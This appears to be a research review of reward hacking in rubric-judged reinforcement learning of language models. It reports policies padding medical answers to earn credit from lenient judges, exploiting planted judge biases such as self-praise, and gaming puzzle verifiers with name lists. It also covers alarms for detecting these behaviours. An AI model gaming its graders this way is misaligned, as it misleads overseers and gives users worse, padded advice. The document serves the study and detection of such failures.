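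In the weak medical run, the panel reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept climbing. The panel therefore still scored the exploited policy far above the untrained one. During the first half of the run, the policy made real improvements while also exploiting the training reward, and it stopped improving only later.

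As a check from outside the panel, GPT-4.1 graded responses to 1,000 HealthBench conversations against the physicians' rubrics. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. After step 200, the weak run fits the definition of reward hacking, because the proxy reward rose while an independent measure of quality fell. The fall is modest. Mahmoud and colleagues put it at 25% of the earlier gain, though the scores they list give 19%.

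They trained only once per setting, so their error bars cover variation from the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs.

### The same divergence in other experiments

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RubricHub's medical prompts, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on the hard part of HealthBench every 20 steps. The model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a science run, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. Every late response in that run hit the length limit, so part of the fall may come from answers being cut off.

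Yang and colleagues give a good reason to track whether two judges' scores diverge during training and ignore the size of the gap between them. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole score curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. They note that this argument fails if the stronger judge's bias depends on what the policy writes. For example, if that judge penalizes long lists and the responses are turning into long lists, its scores can fall without any loss of quality.

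They also tried leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. Claude's average score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. We would expect this if the ordinary policy had been exploiting a fixed set of criteria, but nearly all the comparisons rest on single runs.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained directly on HealthBench and used a different panel (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The training reward rose while the panel's score fell, whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini, so the problem isn't confined to one old model.

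*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical policies trained three times each with Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, as the judge. Before training, the policies' answers met about a quarter of the physicians' criteria according to a judge from the same family but not according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, this share was nearly half. Together, these experiments make it unlikely that Mahmoud and colleagues' main result was peculiar to one run or one panel.

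### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's and the panel's explanations for their marks and wrote one sentence on why the judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences.

| Kind of error | Share | What the judge does | Example for the pregnancy question |
|---|---|---|---|
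| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | The criterion requires a blood pressure check and a call to the maternity unit, and the response mentions only the call |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Credits something that the response never states | The criterion requires naming pre-eclampsia, and the response says that headaches in pregnancy can be serious |
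| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | The criterion requires a warning against ibuprofen, and the response warns against aspirin |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from general limits of rubric marking rather than one model's blind spots. Their method may have produced some of that uniformity, because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to name the structural requirement the judge had failed to enforce without mentioning the subject, which limited the range of possible answers.

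Fan and Yoon give a real case of the second kind. A patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure how common this is, they then took 1,000 responses that the training judge had credited and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied one criterion, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only 11 points lower after the required content was removed than after general remarks were removed.

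The test assumes that GPT-5.5 found and deleted all the relevant content. But it gives stronger evidence than a disagreement between judges, because the experimenters changed the response themselves and so have a good idea of what the mark should be. A trainer could also use it to reject a judge before any training run.

### Comparing the policy with itself

A panel needs three calls to expensive models for every response it grades. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no judge at all. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation goes as follows:

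1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 test questions.
2. For each response, compute the average log-probability per token with the rubric still in the prompt. Call this $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same text. Call this $\ell_{\text{plain}}$.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and average the results over all the responses:

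$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{plain}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, that token contributes log(0.3/0.6), or −0.69. The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative, because responses written with the rubric are more probable when the policy can see it. With its sign reversed, $\Delta$ estimates the forward KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. $\Delta$ rises towards zero as the policy learns to write responses that satisfy rubrics it hasn't seen.

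The policy with the rubric in its prompt is a self-teacher, like the one in rubric-guided self-distillation, except that nobody trains on its probabilities. We can therefore compare the gap $\Delta$, a teacher's signal, with an external judge's reward. If the reward keeps rising after $\Delta$ has stopped rising, the policy is getting better at satisfying the judge without getting closer to how it would answer with the rubric in its prompt.

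Within each of the four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The weak judge's reward peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so it gave no signal to stop early.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because two curves that both climb steeply and then flatten will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The turning points are better evidence, but only the runs with a weak judge have a clear one well before the end, and there were just two such runs with the 7-billion-parameter policy and one with each larger policy. The gap's peak came at the same step as the panel's for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter medical policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter one.

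Stopping at the right moment also mattered little here, because the panel reward had mostly levelled off. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The gap would be a more valuable signal in a run like Yang and colleagues' science run, where quality fell sharply, but they did not measure the gap.

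Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the gap closing. If the policy were getting worse at using the rubric, the reward for responses written with it would have fallen toward the reward for responses written without it. But the panel reward for responses written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in the weak medical run and between 0.65 and 0.69 in the weak science run, always far above the reward for those written without it. If longer, more formulaic responses were closing the gap, it should have closed further under the weak judge in medicine, where responses grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge. Instead, the gap stalled under the weak judge.

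### What the gap assumes

The gap $\Delta$ is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that a training record can't reveal whether a verifier accepts errors. Anyone with the record and the rubrics can compute $\Delta$, and its value is the same whether "take paracetamol and lie down" is good or dangerous advice.

The proof concerns alarms that must work for every possible notion of correctness, whereas the gap works only if the policy, when told what a criterion requires, does roughly what a competent reader would expect. The policy learned to do this in its original training, so the ability doesn't depend on the judge that supplies the reward.

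The assumption seems reasonable for the two datasets in the study. On the medical prompts, the untrained model had a panel reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubrics and 0.25 when it couldn't, so it evidently understood most of the criteria. Establishing this required a panel of stronger judges, so a trainer who relies on the gap without consulting such judges is assuming, without checking, that the model understands the criteria.

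The assumption fails if the policy and the judge misread a criterion in the same way. Suppose a policy is told to ask where the patient lives but instead writes that guidelines vary by region, and the judge gives it credit. Training would then close the gap while raising the reward, so neither measure would reveal the problem.

### When the panel can't see the rubric

The tests so far treated the rubric as the standard and checked only whether the training judge applied it properly. Mahmoud and colleagues next paired responses from the untrained model with responses from the final policy of the medical run that used the strong judge. The three panel models compared each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

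The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Since the same three models judged both times, a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. After excluding ties, 432 of the 500 prompts remained, and on 304 of them (70%) the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

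The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This was the run that had looked healthy. The exploitation rate was flat, the panel reward followed the training reward, and the self-internalization gap kept closing until the end. All three signals depend on the rubric, so none can reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover.

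A better training judge still helped. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Both problems therefore lower the rating, and a better judge removes only one of them.

### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes and rarely check for faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of a fault, such as having no medically incorrect statements, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a doctor can list what a good answer to the pregnancy question should include, but not every false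 or pointless thing that a bad answer might add.

Training changed the policy accordingly. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

To relate these changes, they followed each prompt across checkpoints, so that differences in difficulty between prompts wouldn't confound the result. When a response met more presence criteria, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were false didn't change (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more false claims because it made more claims overall, not because each claim was more likely to be false, but a patient who believed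 the whole response would still be misled about more things.

HealthBench's own rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria. On its prompts, the same trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, which fits the explanation. But Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all this evidence is correlational, and they suggest changing the rubrics and measuring the effect.

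Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran such an experiment with the same starting model and medical prompts from the same collection. GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the untrained model without seeing a rubric, following the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had written:

| Training reward | Wins against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
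| Ordinary rubric reward | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two extra criteria, requiring that everything be necessary and correct | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric reward combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Precision, $P$, is the share of a response's sentences that are both factually correct and needed to meet some criterion. It is combined with the ordinary rubric reward, $R$, to give a reward of $2PR/(P+R)$. A padded response with $R = 0.8$ and $P = 0.2$ gets 0.32, while a response with $R = P = 0.6$ gets 0.6, so the policy can't make up for padding by meeting more criteria.

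The second row of the table counts against the simplest version of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. If the balance of weights were the whole problem, shifting weight to the absence criteria should have helped much more. But those criteria forbid only particular faults, so extra weight on them does nothing about unlisted ones. The two extra criteria in the third row do cover unlisted faults but made almost no difference. One likely reason is that a long response nearly always contains something unnecessary or wrong, so every response in a rollout group fails these two criteria, and GRPO can't use them to tell better responses from worse ones. Precision avoids this by giving credit sentence by sentence.

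*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to summing rubric scores. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on ordinary rubric rewards replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. A policy can offset missing the decision that matters with easy points elsewhere, just as the response that recommended ibuprofen outscored the safe one under the earlier rubric.

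The paper tests this by keeping every criterion word for word and changing only how the marks turn into a reward. Ordinary training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training from 54.1 to 26.0. The score was 34.9 when a group of criteria earned credit only if all of them held, and 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score for the whole list. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but the score was still only 27.1, so length alone isn't the cause.

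Even the best of these changes recovered less than 40% of the loss. Adding up marks therefore explains part of the loss, and faults that no criterion mentions may well explain much of the rest.

### How far to trust judges without a rubric

A verdict given without a rubric can also be wrong, and it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to count false claims and to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they specify in advance which fault to penalize.

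Ryu and colleagues trained one policy with a precision measure based on criteria fixed in advance. It won 20.7% of its comparisons with the untrained model under these instructions, but 88.6% under another study's instructions. Its responses were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's, so the second set of instructions probably penalized long responses much less. Ryu and colleagues didn't try those instructions on the policy trained with the ordinary rubric reward, so we don't know whether that policy would still have lost.

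The choice of judge matters as well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the share of comparisons in which two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to one trained on ordinary rubric rewards:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

These are averages over three training runs. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, so the reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found also appears with different judges and repeated runs. In science, the result depends on the judge. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make responses worse overall.

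Only a few parts of this evidence involve human judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The panel members reached macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, reached 76.3 and 74.5. By this measure, the panel was no better than the strong judge and only a few points better than the weak one.

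However, the experts had marked responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these judges. Judges that differ by a few points on ordinary responses can differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit them, and the panel's accuracy on exploitative responses remains unknown. The experts also marked single criteria and never chose between whole responses, so the finding that the untrained model gives better medical answers still depends on the preferences of language models.

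## How well do such alarms work where the truth is known?

There is no answer key for checking a panel's verdicts on medical advice, so the experiments with stronger judges can't show how often a disagreement is a false alarm or how much hacking the panel misses. Measuring either requires a setting where researchers can count the hacks. An alarm's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of hacks it catches.

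### Planting a bias in the judge

One way to know the truth is to build the flaw yourself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment with this reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. Training uses only the total, but the researchers log the two parts separately.

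They planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias rewards particular words, such as "empower". The tone bias rewards blessings and warm closing phrases, the self-praise bias rewards claims that the response is good, and the format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure. Under the self-praise bias, a bad answer to the pregnancy question would gain half a point by adding that it fully addresses the user's concerns.

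Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on the instruction-following dataset and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

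| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instruction following | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

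The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad responses. Hacking started late for features that good responses tended to lack, as we would expect from Moya and colleagues' leakage term. A trial run of 400 steps would not have revealed a problem with either self-praising judge.

The detector in the last column is a language-model agent that reads the training log. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the split between clean score and bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, writes small programs to count it, and narrows down the step where it began to spread. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. Each run cost about five cents to check. Most of the error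 came from the format run, where hacking spread so gradually that its start falls anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the threshold. A simpler monitor, which judged sampled responses from 16 steps without comparing them across steps, missed the hacking in three runs.

This is compatible with the proof that accepted errors can't be detected from a log alone, because the agent also has prior knowledge that patients don't want self-praise. It should work on other open-ended tasks where the policy picks up a visible habit. I expect it to work much less well against invented warning signs, which look like real ones.

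The test also included only hacked runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The two runs in which hacking never took off could have been used to start measuring it. CHERRL also can't test disagreement between judges as an alarm, because the researchers define hacking partly by the gap between the biased and clean scores.

### Scoring every response exactly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score. The model explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the other features take. The true score falls if an explanation leaves out a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

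They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against seven kinds of faulty verifier. The exact verifier also scored every response, but its scores were not used in training. The untrained model's true score was 0.73. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a separate run.

| Training verifier | Its fault | Its score minus the true score, late in training | True score after training |
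|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | +0.46, +0.56 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall-only | Counts the relevant features and ignores the rest | +0.47 | 0.69 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only "allow" or "block" | +0.23 | 0.71 |
| Noisy | Misreads 30% of features at random | −0.20 | 0.64 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | −0.31, −0.38 | 0.88, 0.84 |
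| Coarse | Confuses related features | +0.02, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Language model | Reads which features the explanation cites | +0.04 | 0.87 |

The policy hacked the sufficiency verifier hardest. On 96 held-out explanations, that verifier's average score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three settled the decision. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of about 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier would give it full marks. The answer with forty warning signs exploits a rubric in the same way.

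When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, the recall-only verifier did more damage than the sufficiency verifier (0.122 compared with 0.083, measured against training on the exact score). Both verifiers ignore padding, and that shared fault seems more important than which one did more damage.

The size of the gap is a poor alarm. The outdated verifier's scores were more than 0.3 too low, yet the policy trained on it did as well as those trained on the exact score. The language model's scores were about 0.15 too high before training, and using them also did no harm. However, its task was easy, since it only read off the cited features and a program did the scoring, and it was tested in only one run. The noisy verifier did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, but this wasn't hacking, because the noisy verifier's own scores fell too.

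Ranking responses correctly matters more, since training compares responses within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this with the selection error $s$, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two responses, counting ties as half. This is the pairwise disagreement rate with an exact grader in place of the teacher. On prepared explanations, $s$ was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.042 for a verifier that lacked one important rule.

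In their first set of runs, the loss in true score approximately followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $u$ is the share of training steps on which responses in a group received different rewards. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the expected damage is 0.22 for a generous verifier and 0.09 for a harsh one. A generous verifier gives the policy something to aim for, whereas a harsh one mostly wastes good responses.

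In the replication with the new software, the constants fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The damage from the sufficiency verifier ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 over ten runs, compared with 0.22 originally. Generous verifiers still did more harm per unit of ranking error. A trainer could use the selection error to choose between verifiers, but not to predict how much a run will lose.

The formula also underestimates the damage from the outcome-only verifier. On 137 of 150 steps, this verifier gave every response in the group the same reward, so there was almost nothing to learn from and no pair on which a second grader could disagree. In one replication run with this verifier, the true score still fell by 0.09 while the training reward stayed close to perfect.

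### Checking the same response twice

Exact scores for every response are rare, but a second check can sometimes expose one kind of cheating. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A loose verifier checks only that the answer labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list with no rule, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east."

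Their method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, renames all the trains and cars and checks the same answer again. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because it mentions trains that no longer exist. If an answer passes the first check and fails the second, it must have depended on the names. Disagreement between the two checks is therefore about as reliable as an alarm can be, though it can still miss cheating that doesn't rely on names.

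GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never used the shortcut. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a model, one on each check. The gap between the two scores appeared midway through training on the loose check and kept widening as the policy learned to hack, while training on the stricter check kept the gap near zero.

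The renaming trick requires a change that provably doesn't affect the right answer. Changing the patient's name in the pregnancy question meets this requirement, but few policies would exploit a name. The week of pregnancy can't be used because changing it can change the right advice.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares two verifiers before training begins. A program generates wrong responses of known types, such as a correct number followed by a contradictory final answer, and gives each to a faulty verifier and a strict one. The faulty verifier accepted a response that the strict one rejected in 49.8% of the mathematics cases, 86.9% of the tool-call cases (structured requests to other software) and 55.7% of the programming cases. These rates depend on the cases Ray chose and on deliberately planted bugs, so they don't indicate how often real verifiers fail.

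Ray's search experiments are more useful. A simple program that kept and varied high-scoring mathematics responses reached an average reward of 0.967 from the faulty checker, but the strict checker accepted only 15.4% of the responses. When the strict checker supplied the reward instead, the average reward was 0.762 and the acceptance rate was 76.2%. Ray did not train a language model, but the experiment suggests that even a crude optimiser can find bugs in a checker.

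A strict verifier can also be wrong. In one of Ray's tests, a standard checker rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. As a second opinion, it would have looked perfect on this test, but it would also have raised a false alarm about every correct call in the same format.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often disagreement was a false alarm in a real training run. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write Python with rewards from a benchmark's original tests, about three per problem. Zhang also checked its programs against a second set of about 105 tests per problem. In an audit of all 2,821 cases where a program passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, Zhang confirmed that the program was wrong in only 47.57%. With two other models, the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%. An alarm that treated each of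 these disagreements as a hack would have been right only about half the time, even though both graders were automated tests.

### When people supply the labels

For open-ended responses, human labels are the closest thing to a known truth. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports such labels for 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 from each of four tasks: summarisation, instruction following, refusing unsafe requests and long answers with citations. The responses came from models trained against GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as a judge. Three people labelled each pair for whether the model was gaming the judge, and the majority decided the label. They agreed closely (kappa 0.78 to 0.81).

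The stress test rewrites a response in two ways. One set of rewrites changes the layout but keeps the meaning, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The other changes the content but keeps the layout. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score, the test computes

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}}$$

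Akter and colleagues measure how much a judge's score drops when a response's layout is rewritten and when its content is rewritten. They calculate $G$ by dividing the layout drop by the sum of the two drops (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and flag the response if $G$ exceeds 0.6. In one legitimate summary, the drops were 0.08 for layout and 0.15 for content, so $G$ was 0.35. In an example of gaming, they were 0.31 and −0.12, because the judge scored the content rewrites higher than the original. $G$ was therefore 1.63, although the paper describes it as a proportion between 0 and 1. The flag is right in this case, but the formula doesn't work as intended when a drop is negative.

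The full alarm also checks the model's reasoning and measures how well the judge's scores correlate with human ones. Its headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% match the results for one condition, an 8-billion-parameter summariser trained with DPO against GPT-4. Over all 1,200 cases, precision was 71.7% and recall was 75.2%.

Akter and colleagues also tested disagreement between judges as an alarm, and it had a precision of 67% and a recall of 66%. In 1,000 responses, 171 of which would game the judge at the observed rate of 17.1%, disagreement would catch about 113 cases and raise 56 false alarms. The full alarm, which is much more elaborate, would catch about 129 and raise 51. Disagreement did nearly as well as the full alarm and much better than an alarm based on length alone.

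The stress test caught only 11% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because changing the layout leaves those faults in place. The correlation with human scores caught 67% to 71% of them. For the invented warning signs, then, most of the alarm's value would come from human ratings.

### Does training tolerate errors or amplify them?

An alarm is worth using only if accepted errors tend to spread, and the evidence on whether they do conflicts. Rad and colleagues found that random errors mainly slow learning. In Zhang's main experiment, training on the original tests instead of the extra ones lowered the final pass rate by only 0.20 points. The share of rewarded errors was no higher after 400 steps than at the start, when the untrained model already made the same mistakes. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost to zero, and Helff and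 colleagues found that the use of shortcuts grew.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that the outcome depends on how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, so they could compute the exact probability of every response. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Its error rate was therefore the same whether each problem had its own accepted wrong answer or all 64 shared one.

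In theory, neither arrangement should cause amplification. The best policy under a KL penalty increases the probability of correct answers and accepted errors by the same factor because they earn equal rewards, so each prompt's hacked share does not change.

Real training departs from this because all prompts share the model's parameters. Each prompt that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each prompt that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. With many prompts and some simplifying assumptions, the odds of a wrong answer $h$ against the correct answer $g$ change at the rate

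$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(g)} \approx \kappa\, p_h\,(u - \bar V)$$

where $u$ now stands for the share of prompts that accept $h$, $\bar V$ is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, $p_h$ is the model's probability of giving $h$, and $\kappa$ measures how far an update on one prompt carries over to others. If 60% of prompts accept the wrong answer, it spreads while the acceptance rate is 40% and declines once that rate passes 60%. An error that every prompt accepts never faces this resistance.

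The results mostly fit the prediction. The hacked share started at 12.8%. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, it fell to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the hacked share ended at 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. Sharing the wrong answer across problems made almost no difference when each problem had its own copy of the model.

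The ten runs averaged 16.0% but ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting level. The contrast was much sharper with GRPO, where the hacked share fell by 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 points in the second. Very large step sizes amplified even errors that worked on a single problem. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for the point at which suppression turns into amplification.

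Counting a verifier's errors can mislead a trainer. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. True accuracy was higher after removing the shared error than after removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at the usual step size and 38 points at a larger one. The training reward did not reveal this difference, as it was at least 0.973 after either repair.

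They offer this as a possible explanation for the conflicting studies but have not tested it on full-sized models. It is plausible, because the gaps in Zhang's test suites differ from problem to problem, while listing the trains works on every puzzle and adding the word "python" worked on every sum. Rubric judges can probably also be exploited in the same way on many prompts, since a judge that gives credit for vague remarks will do so on thousands of them. That would fit the rising exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their weak judge.

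The model being trained also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and one secure verifier. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from programs with ordinary bugs that passed incomplete tests, so here too the gap overstated the amount of hacking.

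EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still did so about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. A lack of alarms while a Qwen model trains may therefore be weak evidence that the verifier is sound, because a different model might exploit flaws that Qwen did not.

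### Applying this to a judge of medical advice

Some of these methods work only with an exact second verifier. The renaming test requires a program that can check the same answer under new names, and tracking the true gap at every step requires a program that can score every response. Li and colleagues' calculation can't be done without knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

Measuring the selection error takes much less data. A doctor could write or choose 100 pairs of answers in which one is clearly worse, and a trainer could count how often the judge prefers the worse one. If it does so in 20 pairs, the true rate is probably between about 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to distinguish a poor judge from a good one. The trainer could also check whether the judge's mistakes follow one pattern across many prompts, since such mistakes are the most likely to spread.

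The choice of pairs matters. Arunkumar and colleagues found the sufficiency verifier's weakness before training because they deliberately included padded explanations among their test cases. A set of ordinary answers from the untrained model would contain few replies with forty warning signs, so a judge could do well on it and still fail on the responses that training will produce.

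## When do two graders err together, and when is the alarm false?

A doctor's 100 pairs of answers can show how often one judge goes wrong, but not whether a second grader would object to those errors. An alarm based on disagreement only works if the second grader does object. It will miss an answer with invented warning signs if both graders accept it. If the second grader also rejects many good answers, most of the alarms will be false.

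### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers used disagreement to restrain policies before they used it to raise alarms. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

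The last formula penalises responses on which the models disagree. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The mean ranks the first answer higher (2 against 1.5), although four of the five models score it lower. The minimum gives the first answer 1, and the penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it 0, so both rank it below the second answer, which still gets 1.5.

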